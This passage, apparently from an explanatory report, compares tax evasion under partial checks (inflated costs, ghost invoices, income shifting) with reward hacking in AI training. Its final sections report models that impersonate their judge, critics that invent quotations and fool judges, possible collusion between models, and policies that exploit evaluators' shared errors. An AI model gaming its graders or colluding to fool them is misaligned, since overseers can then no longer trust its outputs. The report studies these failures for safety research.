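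In Lobel and colleagues' simulation, the revenue lost to firms escaping below the threshold was only about 1% of what the minimum tax raised, because large firms pay most of the tax. Unfairness could be a bigger problem, since two similar firms might owe very different amounts only because one was willing to misreport.

Guatemala exempted firms from the minimum tax if their gross margin, meaning turnover minus the direct cost of the goods sold, was no more than 4% of turnover. Gross margin was meant to be a separate measure from profit, but a firm could lower it by inflating its direct costs. Suppose a firm has a turnover of 100, direct costs of 94 and other costs of 3.5. Its profit is 2.5, and it owes the minimum tax of 0.93. If it reports 2 of its other costs as direct costs, its gross margin falls from 6% to 4%. It is then exempt and owes 31% of its profit, or 0.78, without inventing any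 costs. If it instead invents direct costs of 2, its reported profit also falls, to 0.5, and it owes only 0.16.

The exemption therefore made it profitable again to inflate costs, which the minimum tax was meant to discourage. Alejos Marroquín found that only firms with something to gain bunched just below the 4% limit. The bunching was stronger among firms that sold goods than among firms that sold services, whose direct costs didn't count towards the gross margin.

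Firms don't use every available way to avoid tax, though. Honduras also exempted firms that reported a loss, so a firm with a small profit could have avoided the minimum tax by inventing slightly more costs. Few seem to have done so. Lobel and colleagues suggest that firms weren't sure whether the exemption would apply or whether claiming it would bring an audit. Reporting a loss also didn't exempt a firm from a separate tax on net assets.

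### When the second base is easy to manipulate

Pakistan's minimum value-added tax (VAT) had a less encouraging result. Under an ordinary VAT, a firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases, so it pays tax on the value it adds. The government also collects an extra tax from importers that aren't manufacturers when their goods enter the country, and they can't get it back if they later declare too little value added. At a VAT rate of 16%, an extra tax of 2% assumes that these importers add at least 12.5% to the value of their goods. When the extra tax rose to 3%, the assumed minimum rose to 18.75%.

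In *Is minimum the maximum?*, Shah (2026) reports that about half of the firms declared value added at the minimum and moved to the new minimum as soon as it rose. As in the income tax studies, firms reported what the rule made profitable. But here the bunching looks less like a sign that firms became more honest, because those whose true value added is higher can understate their sale prices, particularly when the buyer is an unregistered business that files no VAT return.

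Almost no firm declared more than 5% of its sales as going to unregistered buyers, although such businesses make up a large part of Pakistan's economy. Shah attributes this to a trade in "flying invoices", in which a firm sells goods to an unregistered shop but sells the tax credit from that sale to another registered firm, which uses it to reduce its own VAT. This would fit the records, but Shah inferred the trade from the missing sales and did not observe it. Declared sales also fell as the minimum tax rose, which Shah links to firms that had to pay the tax despite heavy losses.

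### Honest firms with thin margins

Under a minimum tax, firms that really earn little are taxed as if they had under-reported their profit. A Pakistani company with a true margin of 0.5% would owe all of its profit under the turnover tax, but 35% of it under the profit tax. In Honduras, the minimum tax took half the profit of a firm with a 3% margin and more than the whole profit of a firm with a 1% margin. This is the problem of two signals on different scales, since the turnover tax gives too high a reading for low-margin firms even when they report truthfully.

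Using a simulation, Lobel and colleagues estimate that the Honduran rule raised tax revenue by up to 30% and reduced firms' combined profits by 10%, through higher tax bills and lower production. Getting the same revenue from a higher profit tax on large firms would have required a rate of about 40% and cut profits by 20%, because firms would have spent more on cheating. A lower minimum tax of 0.5% would have cost firms 0.5% of their profits, but it would have raised revenue by less than 4%.

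The simulation doesn't cover firms that close because of the tax. Lobel and colleagues tried to measure closures separately, but their results depended on which firms they included and failed a placebo test on years before the tax existed. It is therefore unknown whether the tax drove viable firms out of business.

Governments have tried to protect honest firms, with mixed results. Pakistan let companies deduct the extra tax from later profit tax bills, but only 1.3% did so. Guatemala's exemption required externally audited accounts well before the filing deadline, and smaller firms often seem to have gone without it. Hungary let a firm pay tax on its actual low profit if it filed a detailed account of its costs and accepted a high chance of an audit. Mosberger points out that this leaves honest firms to prove that their costs are real. But it also makes the exemption much riskier for firms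 that invent costs.

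## What do taxpayers do when only part of the return is cross-checked?

Taxpayers tend to report the checked part more accurately and offset the extra tax by misreporting the parts that nobody checks. In Ecuador, companies that raised their declared revenue after a cross-check raised their declared costs by almost as much, so they paid little extra tax.

A cross-check compares what a taxpayer reports with what someone else reports about the same transaction. Employers report wages, banks report interest and, in some countries, business customers report what they bought. Economists call this third-party reporting. It gives the government a second source of information about part of the existing tax base, whereas a minimum tax adds a second base.

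### Where cross-checks work best

The strongest evidence for cross-checks comes from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 people, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority chose half of them at random for a thorough audit. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the income they declared that third parties also reported.

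The United States has a similar gap. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated that people properly reported 99% of wages and salaries in 2006, but only 44% of income with little or no third-party reporting (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017, *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*). Cross-checks may not explain the whole gap, since American employers also deduct tax from wages before paying them.

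Wages are easy to check because the employer reports the whole amount, but third parties usually see only some of the revenue and costs that determine a firm's profit.

### Ecuador's notices about revenue

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied Ecuador's first large-scale use of third-party data. For each company, the tax authority added up the purchases that other firms had reported making from it, and supplemented the total with records of card sales, exports and bank interest. In 24% of company tax returns, declared revenue was below the third-party figure. Even that figure was usually too low, because cash sales to consumers rarely leave a third-party record.

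In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed companies almost 8,000 notices asking them to file corrected returns for 2008, 2009 and 2010. Those years were over, so companies could change only what they reported, not what they had produced or sold.

Most companies did not respond to the request. Within about three months, 19% had filed a new return for 2008, 11% for 2009 and 16% for 2010. Some never received the email. Those that did had little to fear from ignoring it, because the authority could prosecute a company for failing to reply only if it had delivered a written notice by hand, which was expensive. Companies with large discrepancies were about as likely to reply as those with small ones.

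The notices for 2009 and 2010 included the tax authority's own figure for the company's revenue. Of the companies that filed a new return, 36% declared exactly that amount. Those that raised their declared revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. The notices for 2008 told companies only that they had declared too little. After those notices, 6% declared the authority's figure, and the average increase was 36 cents per dollar. Companies seem to have corrected what they thought the authority could see, and to have underestimated how much that was.

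However, companies also raised their declared costs by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue they declared. The notices brought in about $2 million in extra tax. If the companies that replied had matched the authority's revenue figures and kept their declared costs the same, they would have owed around $23 million more.

### One return before and after a notice

The authority's sample notice lists a declared revenue of $190,500 and a third-party figure of $255,300. Suppose this company had declared costs of $180,000, and now raises its declared revenue to the third-party figure and its declared costs by the average 96 cents per dollar of added revenue. Ecuadorian companies had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax was 21.25% of profit.

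| | Original return | New return, costs raised | New return, costs unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,000 | $242,208 | $180,000 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $13,092 | $75,300 |
| Profit margin | 5.5% | 5.1% | 29.5% |
| Tax | $2,231 | $2,782 | $16,001 |

The company has added $64,800 of revenue and pays only $551 more tax. With unchanged costs, it would have paid $13,770 more.

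Some of the added costs may be real, since a company that hides sales has a reason to hide purchases too. A small profit looks more plausible for a small company. In 26% of all returns, declared costs were below the amount that suppliers and customs had reported. Mismatched records don't always mean evasion. In Ugandan VAT returns, Almunia, Hjort and colleagues found that buyers and sellers reported different amounts 79% of the time, and they estimate that a quarter of firms misreported in ways that raised their own tax.

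But Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the Ecuadorian companies were only correcting mistakes. Of those that raised their revenue, 38% had originally declared none at all, which is hard to do by accident. If a company had forgotten part of its business, the added part should have had a profit margin similar to the rest, but the correlation between the two margins was −0.01. The cost that companies changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify. The researchers conclude that at least part of the added costs was probably fake, though they can't tell how much.

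### Why companies offset the correction

In the toy model of score inflation, each trick has its own cost, so an agent blocked from using one trick doesn't use another more, whereas the Ecuadorian companies did. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, companies do this because the chance of punishment depends on the reported profit margin. Tax officials told the researchers that they chose companies to audit partly by margin, and many owners and accountants reported watching their margins closely.

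The model also assumes that declaring less revenue than the third-party figure carries the highest risk of punishment. A company that replies to a notice therefore raises its declared revenue to that figure and then chooses again how much to declare in costs. Each extra dollar of declared costs saves tax but lowers the declared margin, which makes punishment more likely. The company stops adding costs when the extra risk outweighs the saving. In the example, its declared margin ends up close to its original level.

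Inventing costs only works if the tax authority can't easily tell them from real ones. In Ecuador, third parties reported some of a company's costs, but a cost that no third party reported could still be real. To tell whether it was, the authority would have needed a full audit, and cross-checks are meant to avoid that expense.

Slemrod and colleagues give a condition for offsetting in a similar model. Let q(R, C) be the chance that the authority detects evasion when a firm declares revenue R and costs C, with R at or above the third-party figure. The firm offsets at least part of a forced increase in revenue if

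∂²q/∂R∂C ≤ 0,

which means that declaring more revenue doesn't make an extra dollar of costs any riskier. If q depends only on declared profit, R − C, the offset is exactly one for one. A firm that considers a profit of $10,000 safe will then declare $10,000 whether its revenue is $190,500 or $255,300.

### Card payments in the United States

Ecuador's weak enforcement might explain these results, so evidence from a richer country is a useful test. Since 2011, card processors and payment networks such as PayPal have reported the electronic payments businesses receive to the IRS on Form 1099-K. Small businesses can still leave out cash sales or exaggerate their expenses, because the form covers neither.

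Slemrod and colleagues used tax returns from 2004 to 2012 to study sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses in their own names. The form had little visible effect on the total income they declared. About a tenth of the businesses that received the form declared receipts within 5% of the amount on it. Some of these businesses take only electronic payments, so the match may be honest. But the most common kinds were nail and beauty salons, which probably take plenty of cash.

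Among businesses that filed every year, the researchers compared this group with businesses whose forms covered less than half of their declared receipts, allowing for earlier differences in growth. They estimate these effects of the form in 2011:

| Declared receipts | Effect on receipts | Effect on expenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the amount on the form | +20.3% | +16.7% |
| Up to about 5% above it | +15.6% | +15.0% |

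The extra expenses were mostly under "Other Expenses", much as in Ecuador. The percentages alone don't prove a full offset, because if receipts and expenses both rise by 15%, so does profit. The researchers found no clear effect on net income, which is better evidence, but net income varies a lot from year to year, and they couldn't compare two versions of the same return as the Ecuadorian study did.

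The form brought some businesses into the tax system. Slemrod and colleagues estimate that 30% of those declaring exactly the amount on the form filed a business return because of it. But people who hadn't filed before were much more likely to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, which left them with no business profit to tax. *Information Reporting and Tax Compliance* reports that effects on compliance also differed between types of business.

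### Invoices from firms that don't exist

Governments can try to close this gap by checking costs too. To deduct purchases, Ecuadorian companies must list their suppliers' tax numbers and valid invoice numbers. A company can get around this by buying an invoice from a "ghost firm", which exists only to issue false receipts.

*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) traced the customers of 811 ghost firms that the tax authority had identified. In 2015, about 5% of the firms in the data used ghost invoices, which made up an average of 14% of the value of those firms' declared purchases. These figures leave out any ghost firms that the authority missed.

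The timing and amounts of the invoices suggest deliberate fraud. December had more than twice as many as an average month from January to June, perhaps because by then firms knew how much profit they needed to hide. Before VAT, 6.5% of ghost purchases were for multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of the same firms' other purchases.

Many ghost invoices were also just under $5,000. Above that amount, buyers had to pay through a bank or by card, so a false purchase required a traceable account and a real transfer of money. Firms could avoid this rule by keeping each invoice below the limit, much as Honduran firms kept their revenue below the threshold for the minimum tax.

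Cross-checks can expose a ghost firm, because its customers report large purchases while it declares little or no income. But by the time the authority notices, the ghost firm may have disappeared and a new one may have replaced it. In 2016, the authority began pursuing the customers instead, which are often large, established businesses. It notified 1,589 companies that it had found ghost invoices in their past returns and told them to remove the deductions.

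About a quarter of the notices led to a new return with lower costs within 90 days. For each dollar in the notice, the companies that replied removed an average of 98 cents from the kinds of cost that a ghost invoice could have covered. Some raised other reported costs, such as labour and inventory, so total costs fell by 72 cents per dollar. The companies that replied did not systematically lower their reported revenue. Their tax rose by 81%, or $20.6 million, which was about ten times the total from the earlier notices about revenue.

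Carrillo and colleagues suggest that companies left their reported revenue unchanged because the authority could compare it with their customers' records. That fits the model, since this time the authority had some information about both sides of the return. But the authority also told these companies that they had used fictitious suppliers, which is often a crime, whereas the earlier notices had only pointed to a discrepancy. Fear of prosecution may explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether the companies later bought invoices from new ghost firms.

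### When one tax affects another

A firm's returns for different taxes are often based on the same transactions. If the firm hides a sale to avoid VAT, it usually has to leave that sale out of its reported profit as well. A change to one tax can therefore affect how much people evade another.

*Tax Reforms in the Presence of Informality in Developing Countries* (Ahmad, Best and Pöschl, 2012) studies Mexico and distinguishes two ways VAT affects the profits firms declare. The "temptation effect" is that a higher VAT rate gives firms more reason to hide sales, which also lowers their declared profit. The "information effect" comes from the records that VAT creates. If a product is exempt, firms have less reason to record purchases and sales accurately, and the tax authority has less evidence to check their profits against.

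An exemption therefore removes a reason to hide sales but makes hiding them easier. Ahmad and colleagues find that exemptions increased evasion of corporate income tax, which suggests that the lost information mattered more than the weaker motive. Comparing tax records with Mexico's economic census, they also find that misreporting to the tax authority was particularly high where exemptions applied. An exemption thus costs the government more than the lost VAT.

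In Pakistan, an income tax increase on partnerships also cost the government part of its VAT base. Until 2009, partnerships paid income tax at rates that rose with their earnings from 0% to 25%. The government then taxed all partnership earnings at 25%, while sole proprietors kept lower rates. In *Taxes, Informality and Income Shifting*, Waseem (2013) finds that many partnerships stopped filing and that some partners moved earnings into sole proprietorships. The number of partnerships liable for VAT fell by 39% in the first year and 60% by the second.

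Partnerships liable for VAT nevertheless reacted much less than exempt ones. Waseem attributes this to VAT's paper trail, which makes it harder for a firm to misstate its earnings or leave the formal economy.

### The weakest part of the calculation

The general rule is that a check on one component of a net figure works only as far as the other components are also hard to falsify. Suppose that firms correct a share a of each dollar of missing revenue, and then add b dollars of costs for each dollar they correct. Declared profit rises by

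a(1 − b).

The Ecuadorian companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar that was missing (a = 0.93). They also added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of revenue they added (b = 0.96), so their reported profit rose by only 3.7 cents per dollar of missing revenue. It would have risen by 4 cents if they had reported all the missing revenue, and by more than 46 cents if they had instead added only 50 cents of costs per dollar of added revenue. The tax authority therefore had much more to gain from checking costs than from checking revenue more closely.

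*Dodging the Taxman* suggests that governments may do best to allow only deductions they can easily verify. A turnover tax goes further and allows none. Governments could instead cross-check the parts of a return that third parties report on and save audits for the rest.

A similar problem could arise in AI training if a grader verifies the facts in an answer but accepts the model's account of how it found them. But unlike a firm that wants a plausible profit margin, the model has no target where it would stop, so it might exploit the unchecked account whether or not the grader verifies the facts.

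## Does it help if gaming one signal costs the gamer on another?

It can help, because a lie is less tempting when it improves one result but worsens another. Large American companies apparently kept their published profits up even when reporting lower profits would have reduced their tax. In an AI experiment, a model was less successful at fooling its judge when a second player earned points for exposing its mistakes. But this works only while the two interests stay opposed. Companies got the US tax rules changed so that high published profits cost them less, and the second player in the experiment also learned to fool the judge.

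### Low profits for the tax authority, high profits for investors

A listed company reports its profit twice. Its tax return shows taxable income, which managers want to be low because it determines the tax bill. Its financial statements show accounting income, also called book income, which managers usually want to be high because shareholders and lenders see it.

A company's taxable income and accounting income can differ without any dishonesty. Brookings gives the example of a machine that costs $1 million and lasts ten years. The accounts show a cost of $100,000 a year, but tax law may let the company deduct the whole $1 million in the first year. Its taxable income is then $900,000 lower than its accounting income in the first year, and higher in the years after.

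If the government taxes only taxable income, a company can report high profits to investors and low income to the tax authority. If the government also taxes accounting income, each extra dollar of profit the company publishes to impress investors adds to its tax bill.

A simple model shows what this does to a manager who is willing to misreport. Suppose that overstating profit is worth s cents per dollar to her, and that the tax on accounting income takes t cents of each dollar. If overstating profit by m dollars costs her km²/2 cents in effort and risk, her best choice is

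m = (s − t)/k.

With s at 15, a tax of 10 cents cuts the overstatement by two-thirds. A tax of 15 cents makes her report the truth, and a tax of 20 cents makes her understate profit. Opposed motives therefore produce honest reports only when they are about equally strong.

In the model, the tax lowers m by t/k whatever the value of s, so a manager who cares a lot about investors responds to the tax just as much as one who cares a little. She would ignore a small tax only if investors punished a small drop in profit severely, for example because it made the company miss analysts' forecasts. Managers do seem to worry about such targets. In a survey that Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal published in 2005, they were preoccupied with reporting a profit, reporting more than the year before and beating forecasts.

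### A tax on the gap

The United States first taxed accounting income from 1987 to 1989, as part of a minimum tax. Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, sets out the rule. Let T be taxable income, P certain deductions that the minimum tax disallowed, and B accounting income. A company paid its normal tax or the following amount, whichever was larger:

20% × [T + P + ½(B − T − P)].

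The last term counted only if it was positive. A company on the minimum tax therefore paid 10 cents more in tax for each extra dollar of accounting income.

For example, a company with T = $100 million, P = 0 and B = $400 million would have had a normal tax of $40 million in 1987, at 40%, but a minimum tax of $50 million. If it had told investors that it earned $300 million instead of $400 million, its minimum tax would have fallen to $40 million, saving it $10 million.

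Early studies concluded that companies shifted their accounting profits in response to the minimum tax. In 1992, Dhaliwal and Wang compared companies that had paid less than 23% of their accounting income in tax in 1986, and so were likely to owe the minimum tax, with companies that had paid more. After 1986, the gap between accounting and taxable income shrank in the first group. Companies seemed to have moved accounting profits from later years into 1986, before the tax began, and reported less afterwards.

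### How the avoidance disappeared

Richmond argues that most of this pattern would have appeared without any tax, through mean reversion. A company may have an unusually low tax rate in one year because it bought a lot of equipment. When it buys less the next year, its tax rate rises and the gap between its two profit figures narrows. If researchers pick companies for their low tax rates, many will be having an unusual year, and their gaps will shrink afterwards.

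To measure it, Richmond pretended the tax had started earlier. He sorted companies by their average tax rates in 1977–79, then in 1978–80, and so on up to 1983–85, and followed their gaps using only data from before 1987. The gaps of the low-tax companies shrank each time, although there was no tax on accounting income to avoid. When he subtracted the average of these declines from the decline after the real reform, which he measured in 845 large listed companies, almost nothing remained.

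Economists express such results as an elasticity, here the percentage by which accounting income falls when the share of each dollar a company keeps after tax falls by 1%. Richmond's estimate was 1.65 without the correction, close to the 1.7 implied by Dhaliwal and Wang's results, and −0.03 with the correction (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.56).

The tax reduced what a company kept of each dollar from 100 cents to 90, or by 10%. An elasticity of 1.65 would mean that companies cut their accounting income by about 16%. The corrected interval runs from a rise of about 6% to a fall of about 6%, so it rules out avoidance as large as earlier researchers reported, but not smaller amounts.

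That smaller amount could still matter, because the tax fell on the gap, not on all accounting income. Richmond can reject a fall in the gap of more than 0.81% of a company's assets. The average gap in his sample was 4% of assets in 1985, so companies could have removed about a fifth of an average gap without his test detecting it. The interval also includes recent estimates for taxable income, which run from 0.13 to 0.2, so the result doesn't show that accounting income is harder to manipulate than taxable income.

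The correction assumes that gaps would have shrunk after 1986 at the same pace as before. This is questionable because the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 46% to 34% and removed several tax breaks. Richmond's checks suggest that any change in the pattern would have made avoidance look larger than it was, which would strengthen his result.

### Did investors hold companies back?

A lack of avoidance doesn't show what prevented it. If the wish to impress investors was the reason, companies with less to gain from high profits should have avoided more tax. Richmond looked at two such groups:

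| Companies | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.03 | −0.63 to 0.56 |
| Little executive pay in stock options | 0.77 | −0.41 to 1.95 |
| Accounting income fell sharply in 1987 | 0.90 | −0.004 to 1.81 |

Both estimates are higher, as the explanation predicts. The group with a sharp fall in income is more informative, because a company that will miss its target by a wide margin loses little by missing it by more. But the evidence is suggestive at best, since both intervals include zero and the data on executive pay begin in 1992, three years after the tax ended.

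There is other evidence that managers will pay tax to publish high profits. Richmond cites Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew's 2004 study of companies that had fraudulently overstated their earnings. Some seem to have paid tax on profits they never made, because a tax return that contradicted the accounts might have exposed the fraud.

### The second attempt, in 2022

Congress returned to the idea with the corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT), which took effect in 2023. It applies to corporations whose accounting income averages more than $1 billion a year. They owe the larger of 21% of taxable income and 15% of adjusted accounting income. A corporation with $2 billion of adjusted accounting income and $1 billion of taxable income would owe $300 million instead of $210 million, before any credits.

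Investors expected the tax to cost the companies it targeted. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* (Gaertner et al., 2025) tracked share prices as the bill went through Congress. The targeted companies lost about 1.4–1.8% of their value relative to others, which is consistent with the official forecast that the tax would raise $222 billion over ten years. Companies best placed to manage their reported earnings did no better than the rest. This suggests that investors didn't expect companies to avoid the tax by reporting lower profits, although it can't show what companies went on to do.

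So far the tax seems to have raised far less than forecast, though public filings give a very incomplete picture. Belnap and Hoopes report in *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) that only 15 public companies disclosed paying it for 2024. Five of them paid a total of $572 million, whereas Congress's forecasters had expected the tax to raise more than $34 billion that year.

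Belnap and Hoopes also surveyed members of the Tax Executives Institute, a professional association of companies' in-house tax staff. Of the 64 who responded, 60% said the CAMT had not changed their company's tax planning, 23% said planning had increased and 13% said it had decreased. The institute chose whom to ask partly by their interest in the tax, and people whose employers may owe it have a reason to describe it as a costly failure. Company accounts, however, show that cash taxes rose from 18–20% of accounting income before the CAMT to 22% in 2023 and 2024 among corporations with average profits of at least $1 billion, though many other things could have caused the rise. The number of these corporations that paid no cash tax stayed at 22.

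All of this is consistent with the Richmond survey, which covered tax planning in general. A company can plan around the CAMT without publishing lower profits.

### Changing the rule instead of the report

One way to do that is to persuade the government to leave some profits out of the calculation. Companies began doing this before the law passed. According to The New York Times' *How the Trump administration is giving even more tax breaks* (2025), Congress added deductions for heavy machinery and wireless spectrum, among other things, after industry lobbying. Such changes cut the forecast revenue from $319 billion to $222 billion.

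The Treasury, which writes the detailed rules, then narrowed the tax base further in a series of notices. The company Strategy, which holds large amounts of cryptocurrency, could have owed billions of dollars because its accounting income included the rising value of assets it hadn't sold. Crypto companies asked the Treasury to exclude such gains, and on September 30, 2025 it did. Within hours, Strategy announced it no longer expected to owe the tax. In October, the natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy disclosed that the Treasury's latest notice entitled it to a $380 million refund of minimum tax.

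The next dispute arose from a July 2025 law that let companies deduct past research costs faster. The deductions lowered their normal tax so much that some would owe the corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT) instead. Business groups asked the Treasury to allow the deductions under the CAMT as well. *Treasury Should Reject Lobbying Efforts to Further Weaken Corporate Minimum Tax*, by the Washington think tank CBPP, objected that the tax was meant to catch such companies. In February 2026 the Treasury let companies keep the benefit of the new research tax breaks, as Cadwalader's *CAMT Guidance Catches Up to R&D Relief* (2026) explains. A Treasury spokesperson has called the notices a practical approach that supports investment and spares companies red tape.

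These changes weaken the trade-off between reporting high profits to investors and low profits to the tax authority. Strategy can still show investors the gains on cryptocurrency it hasn't sold, but those gains no longer count towards the minimum tax. Each exclusion gives companies another kind of profit they can publish without extra tax. An audit would find nothing wrong, because the companies report accurately under the new rules.

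The rules are still unsettled. In May 2026 a Treasury official said the department would propose the full regulations again in February 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury to Repropose Book Minimum Tax Rule Package in 2027* (2026). In August the American Institute of CPAs, which represents accountants, asked for revisions to three recent notices, according to Cohn's *AICPA wants changes in corporate AMT rules* (2026).

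### Buyers against sellers

Value-added tax (VAT) similarly gives two firms opposing incentives. A seller owes VAT on a sale and so wants to hide it, but a business customer wants to declare the same purchase because it can deduct the VAT it paid.

Suppose a carpenter sells a table to a shop for $1,000 plus 19% VAT, the rate in Chile. The carpenter owes the government $190, and the shop deducts $190 from its own VAT bill. If the carpenter doesn't report the sale, the shop's deduction exposes him. The two could agree to trade without an invoice, but the shop would then lose the $190 that the carpenter saved, so together they would gain nothing.

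The arrangement stops working when the shop sells the table to a household for $1,500 plus $285 VAT. The household can't deduct the tax, so it has no use for an invoice. If the shop hides the sale and takes $100 off the price, both gain at the government's expense.

Dina Pomeranz tested this reasoning with the Chilean tax authority in two randomised experiments covering more than 400,000 firms, reported in *No Taxation without Information* (2015). In the first, the authority warned a random selection of firms by letter that it would monitor them more closely. If invoices already deterred evasion, the warning should have changed little where a business customer held a copy of the invoice. As predicted, the letters had much more effect on declared sales to final consumers than on declared sales to other firms.

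In the second experiment, the tax authority told some small firms it suspected of evasion that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, but their business customers did not. A firm that expects an audit has a reason to ask for an invoice for everything it buys, which forces its suppliers to declare those sales. Evasion can also spread from the unprotected retail end of the chain to firms further back. A shop that hides its sales to households may prefer to buy some of its stock without an invoice, since large purchases would look odd beside small declared sales.

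The opposition also fails if the seller does not fear a tax bill. Ecuador's ghost firms could sell false invoices because they expected to disappear before the tax authority tried to collect.

### A critic that earns points for finding mistakes

An AI developer can set up the same kind of conflict by rewarding a second player for exposing the first one's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that it can reduce reward hacking during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout.

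In debate training, a solver writes a solution and a critic then argues that it is wrong. A judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic gets the rest, so if six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model learns both roles, but after training, developers use it only as the solver.

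The researchers compared this with two other ways of rewarding the solver. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the reward came from the known answers, which the other two methods never used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). This gain in peak accuracy is small, but what happened after the peak matters more, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

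With the judge alone, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic added, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver didn't learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally labelled a problem as flawed.

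For debate training, the researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore come from slower learning rather than from the critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, whether or not it is. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because length easily swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if the critic wins against every solution, the solver gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

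The researchers stopped the critic from dominating by penalising critiques longer than a set limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but the limit may have prevented it from explaining subtle errors. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it still quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict. Asking it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them still increased its reward.

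When the judge could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to that of the stronger judge with a critic and no reply. However, the solver's replies were often as aggressive as the critic's attacks.

Preliminary runs suggest that the critic has to learn along with the solver, since a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than those of the judge alone. But training the critic doesn't guarantee success. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, so the critic had fewer real mistakes to find.

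Mathematics also suits debate because a critic can point to a specific wrong step. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no clear answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones.

Like the carpenter and the shop, the solver and the critic gain nothing overall by working together, because their rewards always add up to one. But this safeguard works only if they care solely about winning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and recommend starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

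## What happens when a model is trained against several graders?

Training against several graders usually delays reward hacking or makes it milder, but often doesn't stop it. Graders built from similar language models make many of the same mistakes, and training steers the policy towards answers that exploit those shared mistakes.

### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of groups of reward models (ensembles) as a defence against over-optimisation, in which a language model's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Five smaller reward models learned from its preferences and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of those preferences to imitate disagreement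 among people. They sampled up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. Judged by the large model, the ensemble's choices were up to about 75% better than those of a single small reward model when some preferences were reversed, and 30% better when none were. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when some preferences were reversed, but more cautious ways of combining them did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point.

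Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. In one test, reward models, alone or in ensembles of five, picked the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger model compared it with an unselected one. The larger model preferred the selected summary 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. Hacking during reinforcement learning was also rarest with different pretraining. But all five members of an ensemble shared some errors. For example, they overrated lists, so about half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data.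 Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and lost their numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

### One evaluator against four

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested the remedy directly by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. An evaluator that wasn't shown the known answer judged whether each solution was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes".

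At first the model graded its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. But when the researchers kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, and many just repeated the final answer or included claims that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, each from a different developer: the model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Accuracy held up when the evaluator saw the known answers to a few of the problems.

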